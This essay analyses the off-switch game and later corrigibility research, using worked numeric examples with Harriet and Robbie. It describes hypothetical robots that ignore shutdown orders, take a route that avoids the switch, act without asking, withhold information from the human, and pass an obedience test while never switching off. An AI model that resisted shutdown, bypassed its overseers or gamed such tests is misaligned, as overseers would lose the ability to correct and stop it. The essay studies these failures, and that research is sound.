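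The example implies that a robot might have no reason to obey an order to switch off, however uncertain it is about the weights. A designer might well give switching off a score of zero on every feature, since a robot that is off does nothing. If the robot can also always choose between some action and its exact opposite, no preferences that it considers possible would make switching off the best choice.

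A robot can also be wrong about how often the human errs. Suppose Robbie starts out 80 per cent sure that Harriet prefers coffee, and she orders tea. If Robbie assumes she errs 10 per cent of the time, the probability that she prefers tea rises from 20 to 69 per cent, and it brings tea. If it assumes 30 per cent, the probability rises to only 37 per cent, and it brings coffee.

Milli and colleagues prove that a simpler robot avoids this problem. It ignores its initial belief and acts on the preferences that would make her orders most likely, a method called maximum likelihood. If her errors follow the soft-max pattern, a wrong estimate of her error level changes how strong her preferences seem but not which action looks best, so the robot acts the same way. It is also at least as likely to obey her first order as any other robot that acts on an estimate of her preferences.

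Neither property helps in the off-switch game, because the robot has to decide, before the human has told it anything, whether to let her choose. That decision depends directly on how often it expects her to be wrong, and about what.

They also suggest a way for a robot to notice that its model is missing something. The robot obeys every order for a while, ten orders in their simulation. For each one, it works out whether it would have obeyed if that had been its first order. A maximum-likelihood robot with a good model should find that it nearly always would have. If it finds many orders that no preferences in its model could explain, it concludes that the model is probably wrong and keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than the ordinary one when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

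The test would not have helped in the example of Harriet's coffee, because with only two drinks on offer, some preference explains either order and Robbie would detect nothing wrong. The same is true when a human can only let an action go ahead or stop it. The test works when there are many options and the human picks one that the robot's model can't explain.

Milli and colleagues conclude that in the long term robots should decide intelligently when to follow orders, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience. This advice is sensible, but it gives up the claim that a robot will accept correction simply because it is uncertain, since a robot that obeys its first ten orders does so because its designers programmed it to.

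### How much error the claim survives

If the human in the off-switch game errs at a fixed rate, the highest error rate at which the robot still defers to the human can be anywhere from 0 to 50 per cent, depending on how sure the robot already is whether to go ahead. The alignment article's "sufficiently rational" is therefore a fair summary, as long as readers understand that the same person can be sufficiently rational for one decision but not for another.

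The limit is higher if Harriet's mistakes mostly concern choices that hardly matter, and lower if they concern those that matter most. For the hotel worth between −10 and +90, the limit would fall below the 1.2 per cent that applies with a fixed error rate if her mistakes were concentrated on the hotels she would have liked best. This may be the more relevant case for advanced AI, because its most valuable proposals could also be the hardest for a person to judge.

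All of these limits apply to the error rate the robot expects, which may differ from the human's actual error rate. Suppose Robbie believes a hotel is worth between −40 and +60 to Harriet, so it should ask her if she errs less than 31 per cent of the time. She actually errs 10 per cent of the time, and asking her would be worth 15.4. But Robbie has watched her order coffee after bad nights and has come to think she is wrong 40 per cent of the time. It calculates that asking is worth only 7.6 and booking without her is worth 10, so it books the room.

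Adding a short condition would correct the sentence in the instrumental convergence article. An uncertain machine that serves the human will let her turn it off if it expects her decision to benefit her more than its own would.

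## The game presented as a solution: "provably beneficial" machines

Russell co-wrote the paper that proved the result, but some of his slides leave out its conditions. In his 2019 slides, *Provably Beneficial AI*, he put two theorems under a diagram of the off-switch game. The first is that the robot has a positive incentive to let people switch it off. The second reads, in full, "robot is provably beneficial".

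Russell stated both theorems without mentioning the human's judgement. The slide before them contrasts a robot with a given objective, which has an incentive to disable its switch, with one that is uncertain about its objective, which "won't behave this way". Anyone who saw only those two slides would get the overstated reading. Russell acknowledged the difficulties, but not next to the theorems. A later slide describes real people as irrational and computationally limited, and the summary ends with "Remaining problems…".

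### What the second theorem promises

In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier essay that cites the off-switch paper as a submission, Russell explains that a robot is provably beneficial if the human can expect to be better off with the robot available than without it, whatever she actually wants. He claims this only for "some cases".

The off-switch game is more or less such a case if Harriet never errs. Without Robbie, she gets 0. If Robbie defers, she gets U_a when the hotel is worth having and 0 when it isn't, so she is sometimes better off and never worse off. This is true even if Robbie thought her actual tastes very unlikely.

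But the guarantee fails if Harriet can make mistakes. If she errs 10 per cent of the time and the hotel is worth −15 to her, a Robbie that defers leaves her 1.5 worse off on average than no robot at all. She still gains 15.4 on average across all values from −40 to +60. Robbie is therefore beneficial on average across the tastes she might have, but not for every one of them. The guarantee also fails if Robbie is wrongly certain that she will like the hotel, because it may then book without asking.

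### Where Russell puts the conditions

In the essay, Russell writes that one can "formulate and solve the off-switch problem", and adds that Alan Turing may now rest easier. Turing had suggested in a 1951 radio talk that people might control clever machines by turning off the power at strategic moments. Russell uses "the off-switch problem" to mean preventing a robot from disabling its own switch. The shutdown problem is broader because a solution must also prevent the robot from causing the shutdown instruction. Readers who confuse the two will think Russell claims to have solved far more than he does.

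Even the smaller claim depends on the human choosing well. Russell states without qualification that she will press the switch to prevent something contrary to human values. Earlier in the essay, he limits the results to "simple cases" and to assumptions that are reasonable "if not strictly true". Later, he points out that people's actions don't always reflect their values. For example, one of two chess players usually loses, but not on purpose.

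In *A Brief Summary of Research on Provably Beneficial AI*, his slides for a 2017 workshop, Russell put the condition where it belongs, just above the theorem. The human will switch the robot off only if that leads to better outcomes by her true objective. She may still approve a bad action, but she will never stop a good one, so the robot does no worse by leaving the switch working than by disabling it. The last of the "current topics" in the slides is what safety margins to use when a robot may be unaware of some of the things that matter to people. Russell was therefore presenting this form of misspecification as unfinished work.

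In *The Off Switch*, his slides on the game, Hadfield-Menell attached a condition to each theorem. He also concluded that the robot has to be more uncertain if it is to keep deferring to a human who makes more errors. In the hotel example, if Robbie's average estimate is 10, a belief ranging from −10 to +30 is wide enough for Robbie to defer to Harriet when she errs up to 10 per cent of the time. For an error rate of 20 per cent, the belief has to range from −20 to +40.

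*Human Compatible* states the assumptions most fully. In it, Russell calls "provably beneficial" "an aspiration rather than a promise" and compares the rational human to the perfectly rigid beam in an engineer's calculation. No real beam is perfectly rigid, but the calculation is still useful if the beam bends only slightly. If huge forces press on it from both ends, however, a tiny bend leads to more bending and then to collapse. Russell adds that the assumption about humans is probably much worse than the one about beams. In the off-switch game, a small amount of human error may or may not remove Robbie's incentive to defer, depending on how sure Robbie already is about the booking.

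Russell also warns that a system can fail even when the proof about it is correct. For example, programmers can prove that a digital protocol is secure, and an attacker can still work out the password from the sound of the keyboard. He thought AI researchers were a long way from proving the kind of theorem he wanted for really intelligent machines. Even so, he was confident that the link between uncertainty and deference would hold in more realistic settings. In the book he cites early work on self-driving cars as support, but this prediction is not part of the theorem.

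### How others described it

In his review of the book, Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020), Scott Alexander describes an AI that is turning its owner's dog into paperclips. When the owner lunges for the switch, the AI concludes that continuing must be making things worse by its own standards, so it stays still, "happy to be turned off". The AI can be certain of this only if the owner never reaches for the switch by mistake, a condition the review doesn't mention.

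Alexander used "solves" for a related problem, wireheading, in which a machine forces people to give it rewards instead of doing its job. He didn't call the shutdown problem solved, and he mentioned controversial mathematics and "big remaining implementation hurdles" and directed readers to critics.

Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* presents a different design as the "first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game", which implies that the 2017 paper wasn't one. Nayebi's agent has separate scores for deferring, keeping the switch accessible, telling the truth, having little impact, and doing its task. The weights rank these scores strictly, so no amount of success at the task can make up for a failure to defer. This agent defers because its designer ranked deference above the task, whereas Robbie defers because it might be wrong about what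 Harriet wants.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not claim to have a complete solution. They ended their paper by writing that it was "far from the end of the story", and left repeated decisions and misspecification to future work. Later critics showed that both gaps can matter.

### More than one decision

When the robot in the game switches off, it gives up only the action it proposed, because there is nothing else to do. In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Freedman and Gleave extend the game to 100 rounds and two possible actions. Each time, action *a* is worth −1 to the human and action *b* is worth 1. The robot proposes *a*, and the human tells it to shut down, but in this version she can't force it to, so the robot decides whether to comply.

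The robot correctly infers that *a* is no good, but it has 99 rounds left and hasn't asked about *b*. Suppose it thinks *b* is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1. Staying on to ask is then worth 0.5 × 99 = 49.5 on average, and shutting down is worth 0. So the robot does nothing for the rest of the round and then proposes *b*. It doesn't shut down when told to, even though it is uncertain, it wants what the human wants, and the human never errs.

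Freedman and Gleave fix this by letting the human also answer "wait", which means "not that, but stay on". The robot can then take an order to shut down to mean that nothing it could do is worth doing, so it complies. But the human has to know more to use the switch properly, because she must judge actions the robot hasn't proposed yet as well as the single proposal she judged in the original game.

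People are bad at evaluating long plans, so a person supervising a robot will sometimes give it the wrong order. The robot can make her job easier by asking about one small step at a time, but then she has to answer a question before it picks up a mug and another before it rinses a plate. If her time matters, a robot that serves her will skip some of these questions, so it will sometimes act without giving her the chance to stop it.

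Freedman and Gleave don't regard this as disastrous, because their disobedient robots mostly pause or look for more information and are unlikely to go ahead with the action the human has just rejected. For a household assistant, that may be better than strict obedience. They suggest that researchers treat corrigibility as a matter of degree and find out how much of it is enough to prevent catastrophe. Their reassurance depends on the robot understanding the rejection, however, and a robot with a faulty model might not.

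### A plus sign in place of a minus

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) examines robots whose designers have made a mistake. Its main example is abstract but can be restated as a lunch order. Robbie can get Harriet a sandwich, which is worth 1 to her, or set off to collect peanut noodles, which are worth 2 if she has no peanut allergy and −50 if she does. The chance that she is allergic is 50 per cent. Only Harriet knows whether she is, but Robbie hears her order before each move.

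The formula for the value of the noodles is 2 − 52θ, where θ is 1 if she is allergic and 0 if she isn't. There is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer typed a plus sign instead of the minus.

| | Sandwich | Noodles, no allergy | Noodles, allergy | Switching off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual value to Harriet | 1 | 2 | −50 | 0 |
| Value in the faulty robot's calculation | 1 | 2 | 54 | 0 |

A Robbie with the correct formula does what the theory predicts. At first it estimates the noodles' value at −24 and prefers the sandwich. If Harriet orders noodles, it infers that she probably isn't allergic and fetches them.

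The faulty Robbie is just as uncertain whether she has an allergy, but its formula ranks the noodles first either way. If she orders the sandwich, it sets off for the noodles. If she then orders it to shut down, it carries on, because stopping would be a mistake whether she is allergic or not. It assumes that she chooses at random less than 1 per cent of the time, and it can explain her order only as one of those slips, so the order gives it no information about the allergy. If it found her medical records, it would favour the noodles even more strongly.

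In 5 per cent of cases, Harriet is allergic and Robbie is faulty. She loses 50 in those cases, which lowers her average by 2.5. Even if everything goes as well as possible in the other 95 per cent, her overall average is −1.05, so she would do better never to turn Robbie on.

This doesn't contradict Theorem 1, because the faulty Robbie has wrongly ruled out that the noodles are bad for her and so expects to gain nothing from her decision. Carey got his negative average by making the possible loss very large compared with the value of lunch, so his example shows that such a failure is possible but doesn't show how often to expect one. But he points out that a wrong prior belief or a wrong rate for discounting the future could do the same damage as a wrong sign.

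One remedy is to wire the switch so that Robbie has to stop when ordered. Harriet can then order the sandwich and press the switch if Robbie sets off for the noodles. She gets 1 from a correct robot and 0 from a faulty one, an average of 0.9. This works until Robbie finds a route to the noodles that avoids the switch. The faulty Robbie takes that route because Harriet might otherwise press the switch.

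Carey then tried rewarding the robot for shutting down. With a reward of 100, even the correct Robbie heads for the switch, and Harriet never gets lunch. With a reward equal to whatever Robbie expected from carrying on, a simple form of utility indifference, the outcome depends on small differences. If Robbie loses 0.01 by avoiding the switch, it goes past the switch and Harriet can stop it. If it gains 0.01, perhaps because it can use the switch's parts for something else, it takes the other route.

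He also found a gap in the test that Milli and colleagues proposed, in which a robot obeys for a while and checks whether its model can explain the orders. Suppose Robbie's software records "switch off" and "go quiet" as the same action, and Robbie always carries it out by going quiet. Every time Harriet orders it to switch off, Robbie finds that she has chosen what it predicted, so it passes the test perfectly but never switches off.

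Carey concludes that unless designers get all of this right, the theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button". He wants a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that would work even if the rest of the system were full of mistakes. The robot would also need a slight incentive to keep the module. He thinks it quite feasible to describe such a system within the assistance-game framework, but he doesn't do so.

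Gleave later wrote that, as far as he knew, Hadfield-Menell and the framework's other inventors had never believed it would stay corrigible under Carey's assumptions. The 2017 paper supports this, since it leaves misspecification to later work.

### When the robot has nothing left to learn

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had also warned that a robot with another way to learn what Harriet wants, such as her old hotel reviews, might disable the switch and learn first. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the 2015 paper on corrigibility, generalized this into an objection he calls the problem of fully updated deference.

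*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an essay on Alexander's later blog, Astral Codex Ten, explains the objection with an AI that has three theories of what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. The AI starts making blue paperclips, but when a programmer reaches for the off switch, it drops the blue paperclip theory. Suppose making the right product is worth 100 by the AI's standards and making the wrong one is worth 0. If the AI shuts down, people will pursue what they want by themselves and achieve a value of 70.

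| The AI's choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Pick red paperclips or yellow staples | 50 |
| Make half of each | 50 |
| Shut down and leave it to people | 70 |
| Avoid shutdown, find out which is right, then make it | 100 |

Without the option in the last row, the AI shuts down, and greater uncertainty gives it more reason to. With a thousand equally likely products, a guess is worth only 0.1, while shutting down is still worth 70. But the option in the last row is still worth 100, minus any value lost by investigating. A clever AI can also foresee from the start that it will have this option, so it has a reason to protect itself while it is still very uncertain.

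If the AI ends up with what people want, they get 100 instead of 70 and have little to complain about. Yudkowsky worries that it will end up with something else. In the essay's version, the AI's designers have made it care about people's favourite colour and, by mistake, about filling the universe with paperclips. It asks people their favourite colour, learns that it is red, kills everyone and makes red paperclips. This AI was uncertain only about a detail, like the agent that Soares and colleagues imagined drugging people to satisfy them.

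### Russell's replies

Alexander published an exchange between the two men. Russell thought the objection rested on a misunderstanding of his proposal. He wrote that an AI could become certain of something so terrible only if its designers had given zero probability to everything except paperclips in a few colours. With a reasonable starting belief, it would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing.

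Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops asking once it expects that further evidence isn't worth gathering, even if it is still uncertain. From then on it acts on the average of the remaining possibilities, just like an agent with a fixed objective. He believes that for any learning rule people currently know how to write down, this average will be far from what they value.

In *Human Compatible*, Russell himself asks whether Robbie will stop deferring to Harriet once it has learned her preferences, and answers "yes and yes". The first yes is harmless because Robbie has learned them correctly. The second applies if Robbie ruled out her true preferences from the start, because it can then become certain of something false.

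In his example, Harriet values a paperclip at 12 cents and a staple at 88, but Robbie was built to assume that a paperclip is worth between 25 and 75 cents to her. Robbie ends up certain that she values a paperclip at 25 cents, the closest value its assumption allows, and a staple at 75. Given a choice between five paperclips and one staple, Harriet would prefer the staple, which is worth 88 cents to her, while the paperclips are worth 60. Robbie is certain that she would be better off with the paperclips, by 125 cents to 75, and treats her protests as mistakes.

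Russell advises never ruling out anything that people might want. He admits that this is difficult, because a robot would have to allow for an unlimited number of things that its designers hadn't thought of. If Robbie's model of Harriet's concerns about the climate leaves out the colour of the sky, Robbie will turn the sky orange to improve rainfall slightly. A robot could notice that it can't explain some of her choices and look for the missing concern, but Russell knew of no working example.

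He also said in the exchange that an AI which stays on only to observe is harmless, and that if it planned anything that might do harm, the original argument for deferring would apply again. This works if the AI can recognise what might do harm, but an AI with the faulty lunch formula would count fetching the noodles as harmless. People may also want to switch off an AI that is only observing because they expect it to draw the wrong conclusion.

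Another reply was that small errors in an AI's objective may not matter, because people who still get 99.9 per cent of the value they could have had will probably be far better off than without the AI. They would be in that case, but a small error in the objective can cause a large loss. The faulty formula for the noodles differs from the correct one by a single sign, and the two agree whenever Harriet has no allergy.

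Russell had a stronger case when he defended having machines learn human values. Astral Codex Ten had suggested that this only moves the problem up a level, since somebody still has to write the rules for learning. Russell replied that by the same reasoning, an algorithm for square roots would be no better than guessing them. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than a full description of them. But he argued that if such a rule worked perfectly, people would have no need to stop the machine and would also be unable to, and that if the rule contained an error, the machine wouldn't let them correct it.

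The essay also objected that nobody knows how to make a system trained by deep learning play an assistance game. Russell replied that future AI might combine deep learning with parts that people can program directly. Neither point affects the mathematics of the off-switch game, but the theorem has little practical use until somebody can build a machine it applies to.

### If the robot is right

Alexander did not take a side, but he pointed out that the dispute depends on whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct. If that can't happen, fully updated deference is not a danger. A Robbie that knows exactly what Harriet wants, and has all the relevant facts, will do what she would have chosen. She never has a good reason to stop it, and she is better off if the switch fails when she presses it by mistake.

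A robot that serves her also has good reason to learn thoroughly before it does anything drastic. If Robbie expects to work for ten years, a month of extra questions takes up less than 1 per cent of that time. The month is worthwhile if the questions have a 1 per cent chance of preventing a mistake that would ruin everything. Yudkowsky's AI stops asking when the answers are no longer worth the delay, but with so much at stake, that could take a long time.

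This is a good argument for trying to build such a robot, but not for relying on its incentives instead of a switch that works regardless, because people want a switch mainly for when something else has gone wrong. When Harriet reaches for the switch, a Robbie that has learned her preferences wrongly is just as certain that she is making a mistake as one that has learned them correctly. To tell which one she has, she would need to know whether its designers got the starting belief and the learning rule right, and Russell wrote in 2019 that there was no widely known engineering method for ensuring that AI systems are safe and controllable.

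## Two later analyses in which an uncertain robot does not defer

Until now, Harriet has always known what a proposal was worth to her, even when she chose wrongly. People who supervise software often can't judge a proposal that well. They know what they want, but they and the program each have information the other lacks.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), whose six authors include Russell, models a human and a robot who may each see only part of the situation. It shows that the robot's best choice can be to bypass the human, even if she reasons perfectly and the robot is uncertain and wants only what is good for her. Neth argued in 2025 that an uncertain robot may also fail to defer because of how it makes decisions or because it cannot trust what the human tells it. Bypassing the human makes her better off on average in Garber and colleagues'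 game, but may not in Neth's examples.

### When each player sees half of the situation

Harriet and Robbie each see a different part of a randomly chosen situation. As in the original game, Robbie then acts, switches itself off or defers to Harriet, and both players receive her utility. Garber and colleagues look for the pair of policies that would give the highest average payoff if the players agreed on it beforehand.

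In their main example, Harriet wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. Robbie has code to delete the files that suits either version 1.0 or version 2.0, and only Robbie knows which. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
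| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

New code crashes the old system, while old code fails harmlessly on the new one.

Suppose Robbie always asks. If Harriet has version 1.0, running the code is worth 3 or −5 to her, an average of −1, so she refuses. If she has version 2.0, the average is 2, so she approves. The average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

Now suppose Robbie runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. Old code brings 3 or −1. When Robbie asks, Harriet can work out that the code is new, so she approves it only on version 2.0, where it is worth 5. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, and no joint plan does better unless the two can talk.

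The incentive to defer, Δ, now depends on what Robbie has seen. With old code, acting is worth 1 on average. Asking is worth −0.5, because Harriet would approve only on the version where the code fails, so Δ is −1.5. With new code, acting is worth 0 and asking is worth 2.5, so Δ is 2.5.

None of this contradicts Theorem 1, which is about a human who stops an action exactly when it is bad for her. Garber and colleagues instead call a human rational if she makes the best choice she can with what she knows. If Robbie asked this Harriet about old code, she would refuse it where it works and approve it where it fails. By the standard of Theorem 1, her error rate for old code is 100 per cent, although her reasoning is sound.

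The paper's introduction credits this result to Proposition 4.3, but the file example is what proves it. Proposition 4.3 covers cases in which one player knows everything relevant that the other knows. There is then a best plan in which Robbie always asks, if Harriet is the better-informed player, or never asks, if Robbie is. The better-informed player doesn't need to know everything. For example, Robbie can still leave the decision to Harriet when neither of them knows whether a hotel has flooded, as long as she knows all that it knows.

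The original game is a case of this kind, because Harriet knows her own preferences and Robbie has no private information. Garber and colleagues point out in the version they published in 2025 at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence that only the robot was missing information in the original game.

### Giving Harriet more information, or Robbie less

Garber and colleagues show that telling the human more can make the robot ask her less often. Their second file example has three versions of the operating system and two types of code, with all six combinations equally likely.

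| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose Harriet can see only the first digit of her version number. She refuses if it is a 1 and approves if it is a 2. Robbie does best to ask every time, and the average payoff is 1.

If she can see the full version number, she can tell 1.1 from 1.0, and she starts approving 1.1. That is right for code B, but with code A she is wrong both to approve 1.1 and to refuse 1.0. When Robbie has code A, asking her is now worth (−2 + 3)/3, or about 0.33, and running the code without asking is worth (1 − 2 + 3)/3, or about 0.67. So Robbie runs code A without asking and asks only about code B.

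Harriet's average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33. It would have risen to only 1.17 if Robbie had kept asking every time. She gains both from knowing more and from Robbie consulting her half as often.

Withholding information from the robot to make it depend more on the human can also backfire. In another example, Robbie offers to fix the bugs in Harriet's program, and only Harriet knows whether she is a novice or an expert. Robbie's help is worth 2 to a novice if the program has few bugs, 3 if it has some and 4 if it has many. To an expert, it is worth −4, −1 and 2 respectively, because Robbie sometimes introduces new bugs. All six cases are equally likely.

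If Robbie knows roughly how many bugs there are, it goes ahead when there are many, because the help is then good for anybody. Otherwise it asks. If its designers give it less precise information, so that it can't tell "some" bugs from "many", the help is worth 0.5 on average to an expert with more than a few bugs. Robbie then goes ahead whenever there are more than a few bugs and asks only when there are few. It asks Harriet less often, and she is worse off, with her average falling from 1.83 to 1.67.

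These examples prove that such reversals can happen, but not that they happen often. Garber and colleagues ask whether cases like these arise naturally.

### Letting them talk

In the first file example, if Robbie could tell Harriet in one word whether the code was old or new, she would make the right choice every time. Her average payoff would be 2, and Robbie would have no reason to bypass her.

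More generally, there is a best plan in which the robot always asks if it can pass on everything it has seen, and one in which the robot never asks if the human can pass on everything she has seen. Adding messages never lowers the best achievable payoff, but Garber and colleagues claim that a robot able to pass on only part of what it has seen may ask less often than one that can't communicate at all.

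The paper's example of this doesn't quite work, because a robot that always asks can do just as well in it as one that sometimes doesn't. Raising one payoff slightly fixes the problem. The example below includes that change and rescales the numbers. It has four versions of the operating system and three types of code, and all twelve combinations are equally likely.

| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
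|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 10 | −20 | −2 |
| Version 2 | −20 | 10 | −2 |
| Version 3 | −20 | −20 | 3 |
| Version 4 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

If Robbie can't send messages, it does best to ask every time. Harriet approves only if she has version 4, and the average payoff is 5.

If Robbie has a light that can be red or green when it asks, its best plan is to show red for type 1, show green for type 2, and run type 3 without asking, for an average of about 6.58. Robbie could still ask about everything by showing green for both type 2 and type 3, but Harriet would sometimes misjudge the code and the average would be 6.5. With a third colour, Robbie goes back to asking every time, and the average is about 6.92.

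Robbie always asks if it can say either nothing or everything, but not always if it can say only some things. In Garber and colleagues' construction, adding a single message can take Robbie from always asking to almost never asking.

Garber and colleagues also prove that taking away messages the human can send can make the robot ask less often, but their example of this is much less worrying. If Harriet can't send messages, Robbie asks in four of the example's twenty situations and switches itself off in the other sixteen. If she can send one of two messages, Robbie asks in eight, acts without asking in four and switches itself off in eight. They measure deference only by how often the robot asks, so they call the version without messages less deferential. But Robbie never acts without asking in that version, so someone who mainly fears a robot that can't be stopped might well prefer it,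 even though Harriet's average payoff is 1 instead of 1.3.

Garber and colleagues studied a human who infers nothing from the fact that Robbie asked and decides only from what she can see. The examples about version numbers and bugs come out the same, so they do not depend on Harriet drawing such inferences. The best response to this simpler human is also easy to calculate, whereas finding the best joint plan is computationally hard in general.

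Such a human can be worse off for knowing more. In one example, vague information leads her to approve most proposals, and Robbie protects her by switching itself off when it has a bad one. With more precise information, she becomes cautious and also refuses some good proposals, so her average payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.33. A robot that served her would therefore have a reason to withhold the precise information. I find this more troubling than the result about deleting files, because a person who doesn't know what her robot is hiding can't judge whether it was right to hide it.

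### Is she worse off for being bypassed?

In the first file example, the human gets 1.75 on average instead of 1, and she does at least as well in each of the four situations. When old code fails on version 2.0, she loses 1, but she would have approved that code if Robbie had asked. More generally, a best joint plan can't be bad for her on average by the model's own measure, because no other plan gives her a higher average payoff.

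Garber and colleagues give two reasons to care anyway. They think it is useful to understand what makes a robot avoid shutdown, whether or not shutdown would be good, and they note that the payoffs may leave out some of what a person wants. Suppose Harriet minds when Robbie acts without asking. In the file example, Robbie does this half the time, which gains her 0.75 on average. If her dislike of each occasion outweighs a gain of 1.5, she would rather have a robot that always asked. Robbie would take her dislike into account if the payoffs included it, so the danger is that somebody forgot to include it.

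*The Oversight Game* (2025), which studies when to apply limited human oversight, leaves this side of the result out of its one-sentence summary. It describes the finding as private information leading "even aligned agents to resist shutdown". The summary is accurate if "resist" covers bypassing the switch before anyone tries to use it. But a reader could easily imagine a robot fighting off its owner, whereas the robot in the example skips a question she would have answered wrongly.

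### How Neth describes the original result

In the abstract of *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth overstates the result by describing the off-switch game as a model in which AI agents "always defer to humans because they are uncertain about our preferences". This omits the conditions that the human chooses well and that the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad for her. But the introduction adds that the result holds "under certain assumptions", and Neth's statement of Theorem 1 includes both conditions.

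Neth argues that the result rests on three strong assumptions about the robot: it maximises expected utility, is certain to revise its beliefs correctly, and has perfect access to what the human prefers. The robot may not value learning if either of the first two assumptions fails, and even if it does value learning, it may not defer if the third fails.

### A robot that would rather not know

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likened asking the human to receiving free information, which an expected-utility maximiser never has a reason to refuse. But some theories of rational choice allow people to give extra weight to the worst that could happen, and Neth thinks designers might want robots to do the same. Such a robot sometimes prefers to stay ignorant because evidence could mislead it, and it gives that risk extra weight.

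Neth gives no numbers for this, but Campbell-Moore and Salow work through a lottery in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (2019) that can be restated with Harriet and Robbie. They use a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak, in which an option's value is the value of its worst outcome plus each possible improvement multiplied by a weight. In ordinary expected utility, the weight is the probability of doing at least that well. In Campbell-Moore and Salow's main example of a cautious agent, the weight is the square of that probability, so improvements count for less.

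Suppose Robbie could move Harriet to a different room. There is an 89 per cent chance that she wouldn't care, a 10 per cent chance that the move is worth 10 to her and a 1 per cent chance that it is worth −10. Its expected utility is 0.9, so an ordinary robot would move her. For the cautious robot, the move is worth

−10 + 0.99² × 10 + 0.10² × 10 = −0.099

and it leaves her where she is, which is worth 0.

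Suppose that Robbie can first find out, without losing anything, whether she cares about the room at all. If she does, the chance that the move is good rises to 10 in 11. The cautious robot then values the move at −10 + (10/11)² × 20, or about 6.5, and makes it. If she doesn't care, what Robbie does makes no difference. Finding out therefore leads to the same result as moving her outright, which the cautious robot values at −0.099, so it would rather not find out.

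By the ordinary average, this costs Harriet 0.9. If she is as cautious as the robot, it has done what she would want.

In this example, Robbie only leaves her in the old room. If staying were risky and moving were safe, the same caution would make Robbie move her without finding out.

But Harriet's decision at the off switch shows Robbie whether she approves of the move, not whether she cares about the room. If Robbie proposes the move and a faultless Harriet decides, she gets 10 when the move is good and 0 otherwise. Even the cautious robot values that at 0.10² × 10 = 0.1, which is better than leaving her where she is. Deferring to a faultless human never turns out worse than acting or switching off, whatever the action is worth, so any decision rule that respects this, including Buchak's, favours deferring or is indifferent. Caution about risk can stop a robot from asking only if the human's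 decision is unreliable or answers a different question.

Neth's other point is that a robot may doubt its own ability to learn. Under conditionalisation, the standard rule for revising beliefs, an agent that learns something should give each possibility the probability it previously had on the assumption that this thing was true. A sufficiently advanced robot would know that following this rule exactly can take an impractical amount of computing and that it, like any physical machine, can malfunction. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that an agent that isn't certain it will follow this rule can be rationally required to turn down free, relevant information.

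Suppose Robbie believes that booking the hotel is worth between −10 and +90 to Harriet, and she never errs. Robbie plans to hear her answer and then make its own decision, but there is a 2 per cent chance that it will draw the wrong conclusion from her answer. Asking is worth 0.98 × 40.5 + 0.02 × (−0.5) = 39.68. Booking at once is worth 40, so Robbie doesn't ask.

Given Robbie's defect, that is the better choice for Harriet. But she would get 40.5 if her answer took effect automatically, as it does in the original game, because Robbie's conclusions from it wouldn't matter. Neth acknowledges in a footnote that the argument about learning needs a robot that makes a new decision after hearing her answer. The argument is therefore a good objection to an assistant that treats "no" as advice, but a much weaker objection to the off-switch game.

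### Answers that may mislead

Neth's second reason applies even if the robot reasons perfectly. Robbie might mishear Harriet over a bad connection. She might lie, deceive herself about what she wants, or say no to this hotel hoping to be offered a better one. If Robbie thinks such things happen often enough, it will do better by not deferring.

Mathematically, this is the same as the human who errs at a fixed rate, and Neth's example uses the belief from −10 to +90, with its threshold of about 1.2 per cent. Neth writes that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume perfect access to the human's preferences. That is true of Theorem 1 but not of their whole paper, which had already shown that a confident robot may bypass an unreliable human.

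Neth's more important point is that designers have to get the robot's belief right if answers can mislead, because whether the robot defers then depends on that belief. Under Theorem 1, a robot with a badly wrong belief still defers, as long as the belief allows for both good and bad outcomes.

For example, suppose Harriet's answers mislead 2 per cent of the time, and Robbie knows this. Robbie believes the hotel is worth between −10 and +90, but the right range, given everything anyone could learn about her, is −40 to +60.

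| | Robbie's estimate | Actual average for Harriet |
|---|---|---|
| Book without asking | 40 | 10 |
| Ask and leave it to her | 39.68 | 17.48 |

Robbie books without asking, and Harriet loses 7.48 on average. If her answers never misled, Robbie would ask despite its mistaken belief, and she would get 18. If the range really had been −10 to +90, as Robbie believed, bypassing her would have gained her 0.32. So by the model's own measure, bypassing Harriet helps her when Robbie's belief is accurate but can harm her when it is wrong.

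Neth considers building the robot to assume that people never send misleading signals. Such a robot would defer, but Neth expects it to be too naive for many real tasks, such as playing Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. If designers deliberately give a robot false beliefs about people, they also can't easily predict what else it will get wrong.

Neth argues that even if such failures are rare, one could be enough to do serious harm, and returns to Russell's example of a climate plan that permanently turns the sky orange. A robot that is fairly confident in the plan, and slightly doubtful that it will learn what people really want, may go ahead without asking.

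High stakes can also lead the robot to ask. Suppose a plan has a 99 per cent chance of being worth 40 and a 1 per cent chance of being worth −10,000, and people's answers mislead 2 per cent of the time. Acting has an expected value of −60.4, switching off 0 and asking about 36.8. The robot asks, because even a small chance of disaster makes the question valuable. It would go ahead with the orange sky only if it badly underestimated how much people would mind, so the problem would again be its belief.

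Neth concludes that the off-switch game fails at its purpose of ensuring deference whatever the details of the robot's starting belief. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues claimed less than that, since they assumed that the robot's probabilities were correct. The criticism does apply to anyone who hopes that uncertainty alone will make a robot defer.

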